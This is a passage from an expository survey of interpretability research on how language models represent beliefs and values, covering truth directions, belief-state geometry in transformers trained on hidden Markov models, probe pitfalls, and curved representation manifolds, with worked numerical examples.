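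Labeling statements as true or false according to the facts gives a direction for truth, as far as the model represents it. If the labels come from the model's own answers instead, the direction is for something closer to endorsement, meaning what the model is about to assert. Endorsement reflects the model's mistakes, as a measure of belief should, but it also reflects flattery, role-play and a tendency to say yes. On easy facts the two sets of labels are nearly identical, and so are the directions. They can be distinguished only with statements the model gets wrong, and the usual training sets contain few of these. CCS uses neither kind of label, but that doesn't establish which direction it finds.

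### Validity and plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used the model's own answers as labels, to study what the model "believes". The dataset had 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises are that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are cats. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. The paper calls a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world.

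Like people, the models often mistook plausibility for validity. When it answered without reasoning first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 percent of those with an implausible one. It correctly rejected 98 percent of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 68 percent of those with plausible ones. The average of the two gaps, called the content effect, was 0.35. It would be 0 for a model that judged validity independently of plausibility.

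Bertolazzi and colleagues computed two difference-of-means vectors at the last token before the answer: a validity vector from "invalid" to "valid", and a plausibility vector from "false" to "true". In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between them was 0.48 to 0.64. Two control vectors, for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower terms, had similarities to the validity vector between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector changed judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector changed judgements of truth.

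Across ten models and several prompts, greater similarity between the vectors correlated with a larger content effect. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. When the models reasoned step by step, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell to 0.10, while across the models the similarity did not change significantly.

The researchers also reduced the bias by changing the model's activations. They subtracted the average activation during truth judgements from the average during validity judgements, and added 1.5 times the difference at layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent.

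Bertolazzi and colleagues interpret the overlap as a confusion of two concepts, perhaps because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. Given the choice of labels, the two vectors may instead share a component for approval in general, since both come from moments when the model is about to approve or reject something. The harmlessness control makes this less likely, because "harmless" is also a favourable verdict, but it doesn't rule it out, because judging a request is different from accepting a claim.

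## Beliefs as probability distributions over hidden states

A truth direction gives each statement a score, but nobody knows what credence a language model should have in the statement, so the score can't be checked against a correct value. Another line of research starts with a source of text that the experimenter understands completely. If the source has hidden states that affect its output, the best possible predictor must track the probability of each state. The experimenter can calculate these probabilities and look for them in a model's activations.

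### Hidden Markov models and the simplex

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process with a fixed set of states. At each step it produces a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities that the process is in each state, given the symbols so far.

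A belief state is a point in a simplex, which is a line segment for two hidden states, a triangle for three, as with the three places where the lost keys might be, and a tetrahedron for four. Beliefs about a continuous quantity, such as the mean of a stream of numbers, can instead form a curved surface, which the next section covers.

Suppose a process has two states. It produces the symbol A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and otherwise produces B. After each symbol, it has a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state. An observer who starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) sees an A. Multiplying each probability by the chance of an A in that state gives 0.40 and 0.15, and dividing by their sum gives (0.727, 0.273). The process may then switch states, so the probability of state 1 at the next step is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682, and the new belief is (0.682, 0.318). The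 observer's probability for another A has risen from 0.55 to 0.64.

A second A would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.781, and a B would lower it to 0.404. If the B had come before the A, the result would have been 0.505, so counting the symbols is not enough. The general rule is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief, $\eta'$ is the new one, and entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, produces symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator is the total probability of $x$. For the symbol A, the matrix has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27), which turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.375, 0.175). Dividing by 0.55 gives (0.682, 0.318) again.

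### A fractal in the residual stream

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from an HMM called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Mess3 stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state has its own most likely symbol, which it emits with probability 0.85. The transformer had four layers, read up to ten symbols at a time, and was trained only to predict the next one.

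The ideal belief states for Mess3 form a fractal inside the triangle. Each symbol moves every possible belief into a smaller region, towards the corner for the state most likely to emit that symbol. The next symbol shrinks and shifts the resulting beliefs in the same way, so each region contains smaller, distorted copies of the whole pattern. A network that represented only the most likely state would produce three clumps.

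Shai and colleagues used least squares to fit a linear map from activations to the triangle, $b \approx Wa + c$, where $b$ is the ideal belief for an input and $a$ is the activation at the last layer. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only two dimensions, so this map picks out a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream. The activations projected onto the plane reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine detail. The fitted probabilities added up to 1, as they always do in a linear fit to targets that add up to 1, so this isn't evidence of coherence in the network.

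Shai and colleagues tested whether the fractal came from the fitting itself, since fitting a map from 64 dimensions might produce almost any shape. They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the beliefs still formed the fractal but no longer matched the sequences. The fitted points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent, and the fractal emerged gradually during training as the network's predictions improved.

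### Different beliefs with the same next prediction

In Mess3, different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next symbol. A network that represented only its prediction of the next symbol would therefore contain the information needed to draw the fractal. To separate belief from prediction, researchers need a process in which different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol.

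One simple process of this kind repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, in that order. An observer who joins at an unknown point expects 0 and 1 equally. So does an observer who has just seen "01", because the random digit comes next. But only the second observer knows that the digit after that will be 0. Discarding this difference wouldn't affect the prediction of the next digit, but it could make later predictions worse. A transformer has less need to retain this information than a person would, since it can access the earlier symbols at every step.

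Shai and colleagues tested a more complicated process, which produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.95. The $R^2$ was only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

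This is the best evidence in the 2024 paper that a belief state is more than a prediction of the next token. But no single layer contained the full pattern. Shai and colleagues found it only by combining the activations of all four layers, which gave the regression 256 inputs instead of 64. They suggest that the last layer drops distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

### How attention approximates the update

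The update rule works through the symbols one at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 update beliefs in parallel. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, calculated as if that symbol were the only one seen. The correction shrinks by a constant factor for each position further back the symbol is.

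In the two-state example, this factor is 0.8. One A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.182, and a step later this increase has shrunk to 0.145. After two As, adding the corrections gives 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827, but the exact answer is 0.781. The sum is too high because it treats the two symbols as independent evidence. In the trained networks, Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal between attention and the MLP, and it closely matched the one their formula predicted. The MLP then transformed this approximate pattern into the exact one.

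The theory also predicted when a network would need a second attention head. If the hidden state tends to change at every step, a symbol's influence alternates between positive and negative. A single head can't reproduce this because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head did worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

### Whether the network uses the belief

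High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a transformer learned to represent beliefs during training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained 15 small transformers on HMMs with four states, and linear probes explained 78 to 93 percent of the variance in the ideal beliefs. Probes on a transformer with random weights did about as well, and probes that saw only the last four symbols did as well or better. The ideal belief depends mostly on recent symbols, and even random attention presumably mixes these into the activation. In the 2024 experiment, however, the fractal emerged gradually during training, which suggests that its fine detail does require training.

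Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network used the plane they had found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They moved activations within the plane until the probe gave a new belief, then checked whether the next-symbol probabilities changed to match. With a least-squares probe like the original one, the probabilities barely changed.

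The explanation lies in how least squares assigns weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty for large weights, which ordinary least squares sets to 0. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 2, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the almost motionless direction dominates. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance carried 92 percent of the probe's squared weight.

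With a suitable penalty on the probe, steering mostly worked. The squared error of the steered predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002, about the same as for directions optimised for steering. The penalised probe was worse at reading the belief, and its triangle was visibly distorted. Testing on new sequences would not have revealed that the least-squares probe was poor for steering, because it was also the more accurate probe there. The network therefore uses information about the belief state, but the plane that shows the fractal most clearly is the wrong one to intervene on. Garg and colleagues' distinction between the vector that reads a feature and the vector that represents it also applies here.

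*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) sets a stricter test, in which a belief about a hidden cause should affect every prediction that depends on the cause, and by the right amounts. The sequences consisted of shuffled groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with a fixed probability. If this probability is 0.8, then given one positive effect, the cause is positive with probability 0.8 and the other effect is positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

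Researchers trained 45 tiny transformers and found a coordinate in the activations that tracked which way the evidence pointed. Moving activations along it shifted the predictions for a cause and for its other effect together, in nearly the proportion that Bayes's rule requires. The networks could also infer a cause from both of its effects for a group of symbols on which they had never been trained to do so, though they underweighted the combined evidence.

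### Several hidden variables at once

Natural text depends on many hidden variables, such as topic, tone and speaker, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with three states each have 243 combinations, so the simplex of probability distributions over them has 242 dimensions. For natural language, the simplex would have far more dimensions than any residual stream, as the 2024 paper acknowledged. If the variables are independent given the text, a separate distribution for each one is enough to recover the joint distribution. Each distribution over three states is a point in a two-dimensional triangle, so five of them need only 10 dimensions.

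Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes, with nothing in the tokens to indicate this. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations, and the planes for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs about the five processes, so representing them separately loses information. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and used more later only if the noise was strong. Large models could therefore contain many small simplexes, though these experiments don't show that they do.

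### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the experiment closer to real language. The open model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, while Jerpelea steered it by adding one of eight unrelated vectors to its activations at every token. A hidden Markov chain with eight states arranged in a ring determined which vector was added. At each token, the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so a state lasted about 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, on the text alone.

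The ideal belief can be computed because, before each token, Gemma reprocessed the visible text without steering, so the next token depended only on the text and the current hidden state. An ideal observer can therefore calculate the probability of the actual token under each of the eight states and apply the update rule. The state this observer considered most likely was correct 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

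A linear probe on the student's best layer matched the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and the state it rated most likely was correct 57.7 percent of the time. Jerpelea also trained a control student on text in which the hidden state jumped to any of the other seven at random. On the original documents, the control reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 percent. Most of the first student's success therefore came from recognising how each vector affects the wording, which does not require knowing the ring. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 of $R^2$ to knowledge of the ring, which helps just after a switch. The two students did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring does not help.

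The ring also affected how the student represented the states themselves, as distinct from its beliefs about them. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each state, using only tokens before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring state alone could not create a ring. A circle with the states in the correct order explained 38 percent of the variance among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders did. In the control students, the correct order ranked near the middle. Jerpelea tested only one ring and one set of vectors, and did not intervene on the activations, so it isn't known whether the student uses these representations.

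### Belief states in pretrained models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave HMM sequences to Qwen-3-1.7B, which was trained on ordinary data and so had to infer the process from the prompt. A noisy version of the fractal appeared in its activations. Replacing activations in later layers with those from a different sequence shifted the model's predictions towards those implied by the other sequence's ideal belief. In the first three layers, the replacement had no effect when the hidden state changed slowly, although the probe was already accurate there.

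Dai and colleagues compared practical algorithms by how strongly their internal quantities affected the model's output. The algorithm with the strongest effect predicts from the last few symbols, using weights learned from the prompt. They conclude that the model approximates the ideal belief from a limited window and does not carry out the full update. A probe for the ideal belief can still succeed, because a good approximation is highly correlated with it.

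Nobody knows the correct hidden states for ordinary text, so *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searches for simplexes directly. In Gemma-2-9B, Levinson found 13 groups of features whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five groups passed at least one version of this test, but none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also responded to steering more strongly than the random groups, scoring 0.42 against their best of 0.36. Its corners seemed to stand for first-, second- and third-person text, but the second-person corner was hard to identify reliably. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

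### Beliefs about a source and beliefs about the world

In a 2024 post about their results, Shai and colleagues wrote that language models "synchronize to their internal world model" as they read. In their experiments the HMM is the whole world, so a belief about the source of the text is also a belief about the world. Records of a board game are similar. The position determines which moves can follow, so a good predictor has to keep track of it.

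Most text reflects the world only indirectly, through its author. Suppose 90 percent of the authors in some collection accept that astronauts landed on the Moon and 10 percent deny it. An author who accepts the landings writes "the photographs were staged" with probability 0.01, and an author who denies them writes it with probability 0.4. After reading this sentence, an ideal predictor gives a probability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.009), or about 0.82, that the author denies the landings, and it expects further denials. A probe that recovered this number perfectly would be measuring the predictor's belief about the author, not its confidence that the landings were faked. The probe that identified the type of author in Andreas's small network also measured a belief about the author.

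The hidden variables researchers have found so far are also mostly facts about the text. Jerpelea's student tracked which vector was steering another model, and Levinson's candidates concern grammar, formality and style. The theory gives no reason to expect facts about the world instead. Many different HMMs can produce exactly the same text, and the ideal belief state doesn't have to separate two possible facts if both would lead people to write the same things.

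Facts about the world influence what people write, so a model that predicts reliable reporting well may need to assign probabilities to the events reported. To show that a belief state is about such an event, and not just the author's opinion of it, an experimenter would have to vary the two independently and find a distribution in the activations that tracks what happened even when the author is wrong about it.

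## Beliefs and values as fields over a space of possibilities

The belief states in the previous section were lists of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Yocum and colleagues define a feature field as a function that gives a number to each point in a space of possibilities $Z$, such as a line, a circle or a curved surface. For a belief, such as one about where in a park the lost keys are, this number is a probability density.

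A field can also represent values. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a value function assigns each state the total future reward the agent can expect from there.

### One probe vector for each possibility

An ordinary linear probe turns an activation into one number. A linear field probe turns it into one number for every point $z$ of the space:

$$f(x, z) = \langle x, \Psi(z) \rangle$$

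Here $x$ is the activation, $\Psi(z)$ is the probe vector for the point $z$, and the brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training fits only $\Psi$ and leaves the model unchanged. In practice, a researcher picks a grid of points in $Z$ and fits one vector for each. If the researcher knows the correct field for every training input, least squares can fit the vectors, as it did for the belief triangles in the previous section. If the researcher knows only the correct point for each input, the vectors can serve as a classifier. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, turns the scores into probabilities, and fitting raises the probability of the correct point.

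If the vectors change smoothly from one grid point to the next, they trace out a copy of $Z$ in activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this copy determines which fields the activations can represent linearly. The reason becomes visible when the inner product is written out:

$$f(x, z) = x_1\Psi_1(z) + x_2\Psi_2(z) + \dots + x_d\Psi_d(z)$$

For a given activation, the field is a weighted sum of the $d$ functions $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_d$, with the entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$ as weights. Different activations weight the same functions differently. The orientation of the copy doesn't matter. If two copies have the same lengths and angles, one is a rotation or reflection of the other, and applying the same rotation or reflection to the activations reproduces every field.

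### The circle

Suppose the possibilities are positions on a circular running track, and the probe vector for the angle $\theta$ is $\Psi(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The activation (1, 0) gives the field $\cos\theta$, which peaks at 0°. The activation (0, 2) gives the field $2\sin\theta$, which peaks at 90° and is twice as high there. The activation's angle sets where the field peaks, and its length sets how high the peak is. Every field has one peak, with its lowest point directly opposite.

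With these probes, no activation gives $\cos 2\theta$, which peaks at both 0° and 180°. Going halfway round the track reverses the sign of any sum $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$ but leaves $\cos 2\theta$ unchanged. The activation can therefore represent "the runner is near the north end", but not "the runner is near the north end or the south end". Representing the second belief requires more dimensions. With $\Psi(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, the activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives $\cos 2\theta$. The probe vectors still form a closed loop, but the loop now spans four dimensions.

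Since $\cos\theta$ is negative on half the track, we use a softmax to turn it into probabilities. Adding two activations adds their fields, and after exponentiation this multiplies their probabilities, which is how Bayes's rule combines independent evidence. If one report gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), their sum (1, 1) gives a field that peaks at 45° and is about 1.4 times as high there as the peak of either original field.

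The same field could also represent a value. A peak at 45° might mean that the runner is probably there or that it would be a good place to be, and the formula is the same either way. The researcher's labels determine which of the two the probe is meant to measure, but only the effect on behaviour can show which one the model has. Okcu and colleagues combine estimates of beliefs and values to calculate how much expected value an agent's move gives up, as a later section describes.

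### Why a representation might bend

Yocum and colleagues applied linear field probing to fields over spaces of several shapes and reported evidence that such fields emerge in transformers. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give reasons to expect curved representations in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They assume that the values of a feature correspond continuously and one-to-one to directions in activation space. Under this assumption, a timeline must appear as a curve and a colour wheel as a loop, though either may be bent or stretched.

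They explain the bending by what later layers need to read. If a later layer needs only a number $z$ between 0 and 1, a simple arc is enough. If it also needs $z^2$ and $z^3$, and can use only linear projections, each extra function requires an extra dimension, so the curve winds through a larger space even though it still represents a single number.

Activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, fit this picture. They lay in nearly chronological order along a curve that bent through several dimensions, with rank correlations of 0.97 and over 0.99 on two standard measures. Modell and colleagues also prove that if the similarity between nearby representations depends only on how far apart their values are, then distances along the curve, though not necessarily straight-line distances, are proportional to distances in the concept.

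*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses the link between shape and readable functions to find manifolds. Its method searches for the functions of a concept that a linear probe can predict best, then reconstructs the manifold from them. Unlike Yocum and colleagues' method, it does not need a grid of points chosen in advance. Modell applied it to Llama-2-7b's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and for 17,381 places in the United States. The probe found many readable functions besides the release date and the coordinates, and it predicted some of them more accurately than the date or coordinates themselves. Five functions of time roughly separated the decades, and 32 functions of location picked out many individual states.

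These are fields over time and space, but not necessarily beliefs in the sense of probability distributions. The activation for "Bohemian Rhapsody" may represent only a single point in time. To study uncertainty, researchers need inputs that leave the answer uncertain by a known amount.

### A model that infers a mean

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of numbers such as "533, 460, 689, 432", drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model had no special training for the task. Its vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so one can read its predicted distribution directly from its next-token probabilities.

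After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the true distribution. They were smoother than the evidence justified, because a histogram of 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100 is ragged. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a prior expectation of normal distributions.

They then examined activations at the commas, where the model is about to predict a number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, produced a second curve at right angles to the first. Both curves were strongly bent. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in two other model families, LFM and OLMo.

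Next, they changed the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700, but their spread grew at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. In activation space, the path went from the region for 300 to the region for 700 through a region of high uncertainty.

An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would adapt far more slowly. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, the mean of all the numbers so far is

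$$\frac{1000 \times 300 + 300 \times 700}{1300} \approx 392$$

and this observer would predict a standard deviation of about 196. The comparison doesn't show that the model reasons badly. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, and text is full of sudden changes.

A much simpler rule could produce the same two speeds. The model could predict from a tally of the numbers so far that gives recent ones more weight. Once the numbers from before the switch have only 5 percent of the weight, the predicted mean is 680, which looks almost settled, but the standard deviation is still 133. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work that describes such predictions as a similar smoothed tally. But a fixed rule can't explain why, when Sarfati and colleagues alternated between the two means ten times, the model adapted faster at later switches, as if it had learned that switches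 were likely.

### The four checks

To test whether the activations contain a field over the mean, Sarfati and colleagues trained one probe vector at every layer for each of the nine means from 300 to 700. They made four checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Separability: can the probes identify the mean? | Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last; guessing would give 0.11 |
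| Continuity: do nearby means have similar vectors? | The similarity changed smoothly with the distance between means |
| Interpolation: can the vectors for 300 and 400 predict the one for 350? | The predicted vector resembled the trained one |
| Transfer: does a probe that separates 300 from 350 work on other pairs? | Only on nearby pairs |

Separability alone is weak evidence of inference. An accuracy of 0.87 after a single layer suggests that much of the information comes from pooling the earlier numbers, which attention can do in one step. Continuity and interpolation add some evidence, because there would be no reason for separate classifiers for cats, dogs and horses to line up in order. The interpolation result is the least secure of the four, since a later reproduction found the same overall pattern but much lower similarities, even with the original code.

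A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations lie on a straight line. The failure therefore doesn't establish curvature or a limit on what any single direction can do, which is how Sarfati and colleagues interpret it. On a straight line, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 puts its boundary near 325. Both 350 and 400 lie above that boundary, so unless the boundary moves for the new pair, the probe can't separate them and its accuracy falls towards chance.

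### Where activations lie and how a probe reads them

The transfer problem arises because the activations and the probe vectors have separate geometries. Sarfati and colleagues compare the activations to the land on a map, and the features to facts about each place, such as its country or elevation. The shape of the land doesn't determine which boundaries are straight. A straight line on the map can separate Australia from New Zealand, but not Belgium from the Netherlands, because those two have enclaves inside each other.

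Activations can lie on a curved surface and still have a simple readout. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a helicoid, a surface shaped like a spiral ramp. If a point's class depends only on its position along one axis, flat parallel boundaries separate the classes, and a single direction is enough to read the class.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a sequence with mean $m$ has the activation $(m, 1)$, so that all activations lie on a straight line, and let the probe vector for the mean $\mu$ be $\Psi(\mu) = (\mu, -\mu^2/2)$. These vectors lie on a parabola. The field is

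$$f = m\mu - \frac{\mu^2}{2} = \frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2}$$

which is highest at $\mu = m$. For $m = 2$, the scores for means of 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the probe picks the right one. The vectors change smoothly, and averaging those for 1 and 3 gives nearly the direction of the one for 2. A probe that separates 1 from 2 has its boundary at 1.5 and fails to separate 2 from 3.

This example passes all four checks, even though its activations lie on a straight line and one direction is enough to read the mean exactly. The checks therefore support the claim that the activations contain a readable field over the mean, but not the claim that the activations are curved. The evidence for curvature comes mainly from the plots of the activations.

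Sarfati and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the probe vectors occupied. The number rose through the layers and dropped at the last one. In the reproduction, the drop disappeared with a different fitting procedure, so it may be due more to how the probes were fitted than to the model. The previous section described a similar problem with the fractal in the small transformer, where the choice of penalty greatly changed the plane the probe found.

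### What the output layer forces

A language model's final step has the same form as a linear field probe, with the vocabulary as the space of possibilities. *FishBack* (2026) gives the probability of token $y$ as

$$p(y) = \exp(w_y \cdot \lambda - A(\lambda))$$

where $\lambda$ is the final activation, $w_y$ is the model's output vector for the token, and $A(\lambda)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some curvature in the output vectors follows at once. If the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 lay evenly along a straight line, the scores would steadily rise or steadily fall, and the most probable number would always be 0 or 999. The vectors have to bend for 500 to come out on top.

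More peaks require more dimensions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer can represent every even split between $k$ tokens only if the activation has at least $2k$ dimensions. This matches the circle, where two dimensions allowed one peak and four allowed two.

The activations are a different matter. For a normal distribution, the log probability of the number $y$ is, up to a constant,

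$$\log p(y) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,y - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,y^2$$

To predict exact normal distributions, the final activation has to control only two quantities, the coefficients of $y$ and $y^2$. If $\sigma$ stays at 100 while $\mu$ goes from 300 to 700, the coefficient of $y^2$ doesn't change, and the coefficient of $y$ grows in proportion to $\mu$. The part of the final activation that affects the number probabilities would then move along a straight line. So the output layer alone doesn't require the curve that Sarfati and colleagues found for the mean.

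The curve could come from parts of the activation that don't affect the numbers, or from the rescaling step before the output. It could also come from predictions that aren't exactly normal, as the numbers 300, 500 and 700 illustrate. Under a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, 500 is about a seventh as likely as 300, and 700 is about 1/3,000 as likely. With mean 700, 300 and 700 swap places. Leaving the rescaling aside, the midpoint between the two activations averages the log probabilities. This makes 300 and 700 each 0.14 times as likely as 500, exactly as in a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. But suppose the model is less precise about rare numbers and gives the far one a relative probability of 1/150 instead of 1/3,000. At the midpoint, 300 and 700 are then each 0.60 times as likely as 500, which makes the distribution much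 too wide. The activation for a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 must then lie off the straight line between the two activations.

Sarfati and colleagues got a wide distribution when they moved last-layer activations halfway along a straight line, while following the curve kept the spread close to 100. Imprecise tails would be enough to explain this, without a separate representation of the mean.

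The output layer may also explain a second result of theirs. They tried to predict the activation for any mean and standard deviation by adding the separate effects of the two, and failed. This is expected at the last layer, because the formula divides the mean by $\sigma^2$. Measured from 500, the coefficient of $y$ is $(\mu - 500)/\sigma^2$. Starting from a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, raising the mean alone to 600 changes this coefficient from 0 to 0.01. Lowering the standard deviation alone to 50 leaves it at 0. Adding these effects predicts a coefficient of 0.01 after both changes, but the correct value is 0.04.

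None of this directly constrains the earlier layers, where similar shapes appeared. But Sarfati and colleagues' main plot comes from the next-to-last layer, and the residual stream passes most of that layer's contents to the output.

### Whether single directions are enough

Sarfati and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, conclude that purely linear representations of concepts are often inadequate. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* makes the same point about networks in general, using the example of a model of a car's position. Moving in a straight line between the activations for two positions passes through states that produce garbled output, and sometimes through the activation for another position, so that the car seems to teleport.

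Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's architecture requires linear structure. The output layer applies a linear map to the residual stream, and so does the part of attention that copies information between tokens. Suppose such a map computes a feature's value as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation. If two texts give the same value, their activations can differ only at right angles to $w$. The information about the feature therefore lies in a subspace that depends on $w$, not on the text.

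The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows mostly from its definition of a feature. Saurez and colleagues define features as ones that a linear map can read, and then show that these features have a fixed linear subspace. A network could still compute with other features. Barez and colleagues point out that each neuron in an MLP applies a nonlinear function, so a layer can combine several linear readings into something that no single linear reading contains. The theorem also doesn't limit the subspace to one dimension, so Saurez and colleagues argue for that separately, based on the pressure to fit many features into limited space.

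Their experiments give some independent support. They trained a two-layer transformer on division in a number system that wraps around after 97 numbers, as a clock does after 12, and replaced the linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model was about 95 percent accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. With some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer allows representations that linear probes can't read well.

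The successful solution was a circle, which is a curved manifold, so linear readout and curved representations are compatible. A linear field probe combines the two by giving each possibility its own direction, and the directions together form a curve. Modell also describes such manifolds as consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. The dispute is mostly about whether one direction per concept is enough, which seems to depend on the concept.

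A single direction often represents a category well. Saurez and colleagues compared the activation for a name such as "France" with those for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, the name's activation was closer to those for descriptions of its own category than to those for descriptions of other categories in 91.5 percent of attention heads for countries and 89.6 percent for emotions.

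*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much of an activation is linear. When a linear feature gets stronger, the activation moves further out along its own direction. When a feature moves around a circle centred on zero, the activation changes at right angles to itself. Comparing an activation with the directions in which it can vary therefore splits it, approximately, into a linear part and a curved part. In a small network trained both to add numbers that wrap around as on a clock and to copy a list of values, removing the curved part reduced addition to chance and left copying almost intact. Removing the linear part did the reverse.

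Mackey and colleagues studied three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found most of the interpretable content in the linear part, except in tasks already known to involve curved representations. They measured this content with a tool that translates activations into vocabulary words. The tool may favour features that correspond to a word over features such as the mean of a list of numbers.

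A curved shape also doesn't prove that the model computes with the curve. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles like the one for the months can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. It also points to a possible exception, which is a feature that stores the cosine of an angle. Scaling up that feature gives a different angle, or no valid angle at all, whereas scaling up a "January" feature should strengthen the representation of January.

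Models may use both kinds of structure to represent numbers. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) cites evidence that models compare numbers along straight directions, although the numbers lie on curved manifolds. According to the paper, a straight projection is enough to decide which number is larger, while the remaining dimensions help to identify the exact number. Similarly, the parabola's first coordinate is enough to put the means in order, but the second is needed for any mean in the middle of the range to get the highest score.

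### Whether an inferred mean is a belief

Like a belief, Llama's estimate of the mean changes with the evidence and goes together with appropriate predictions. Sarfati and colleagues call it a posterior belief, meaning a probability distribution that takes the evidence into account.

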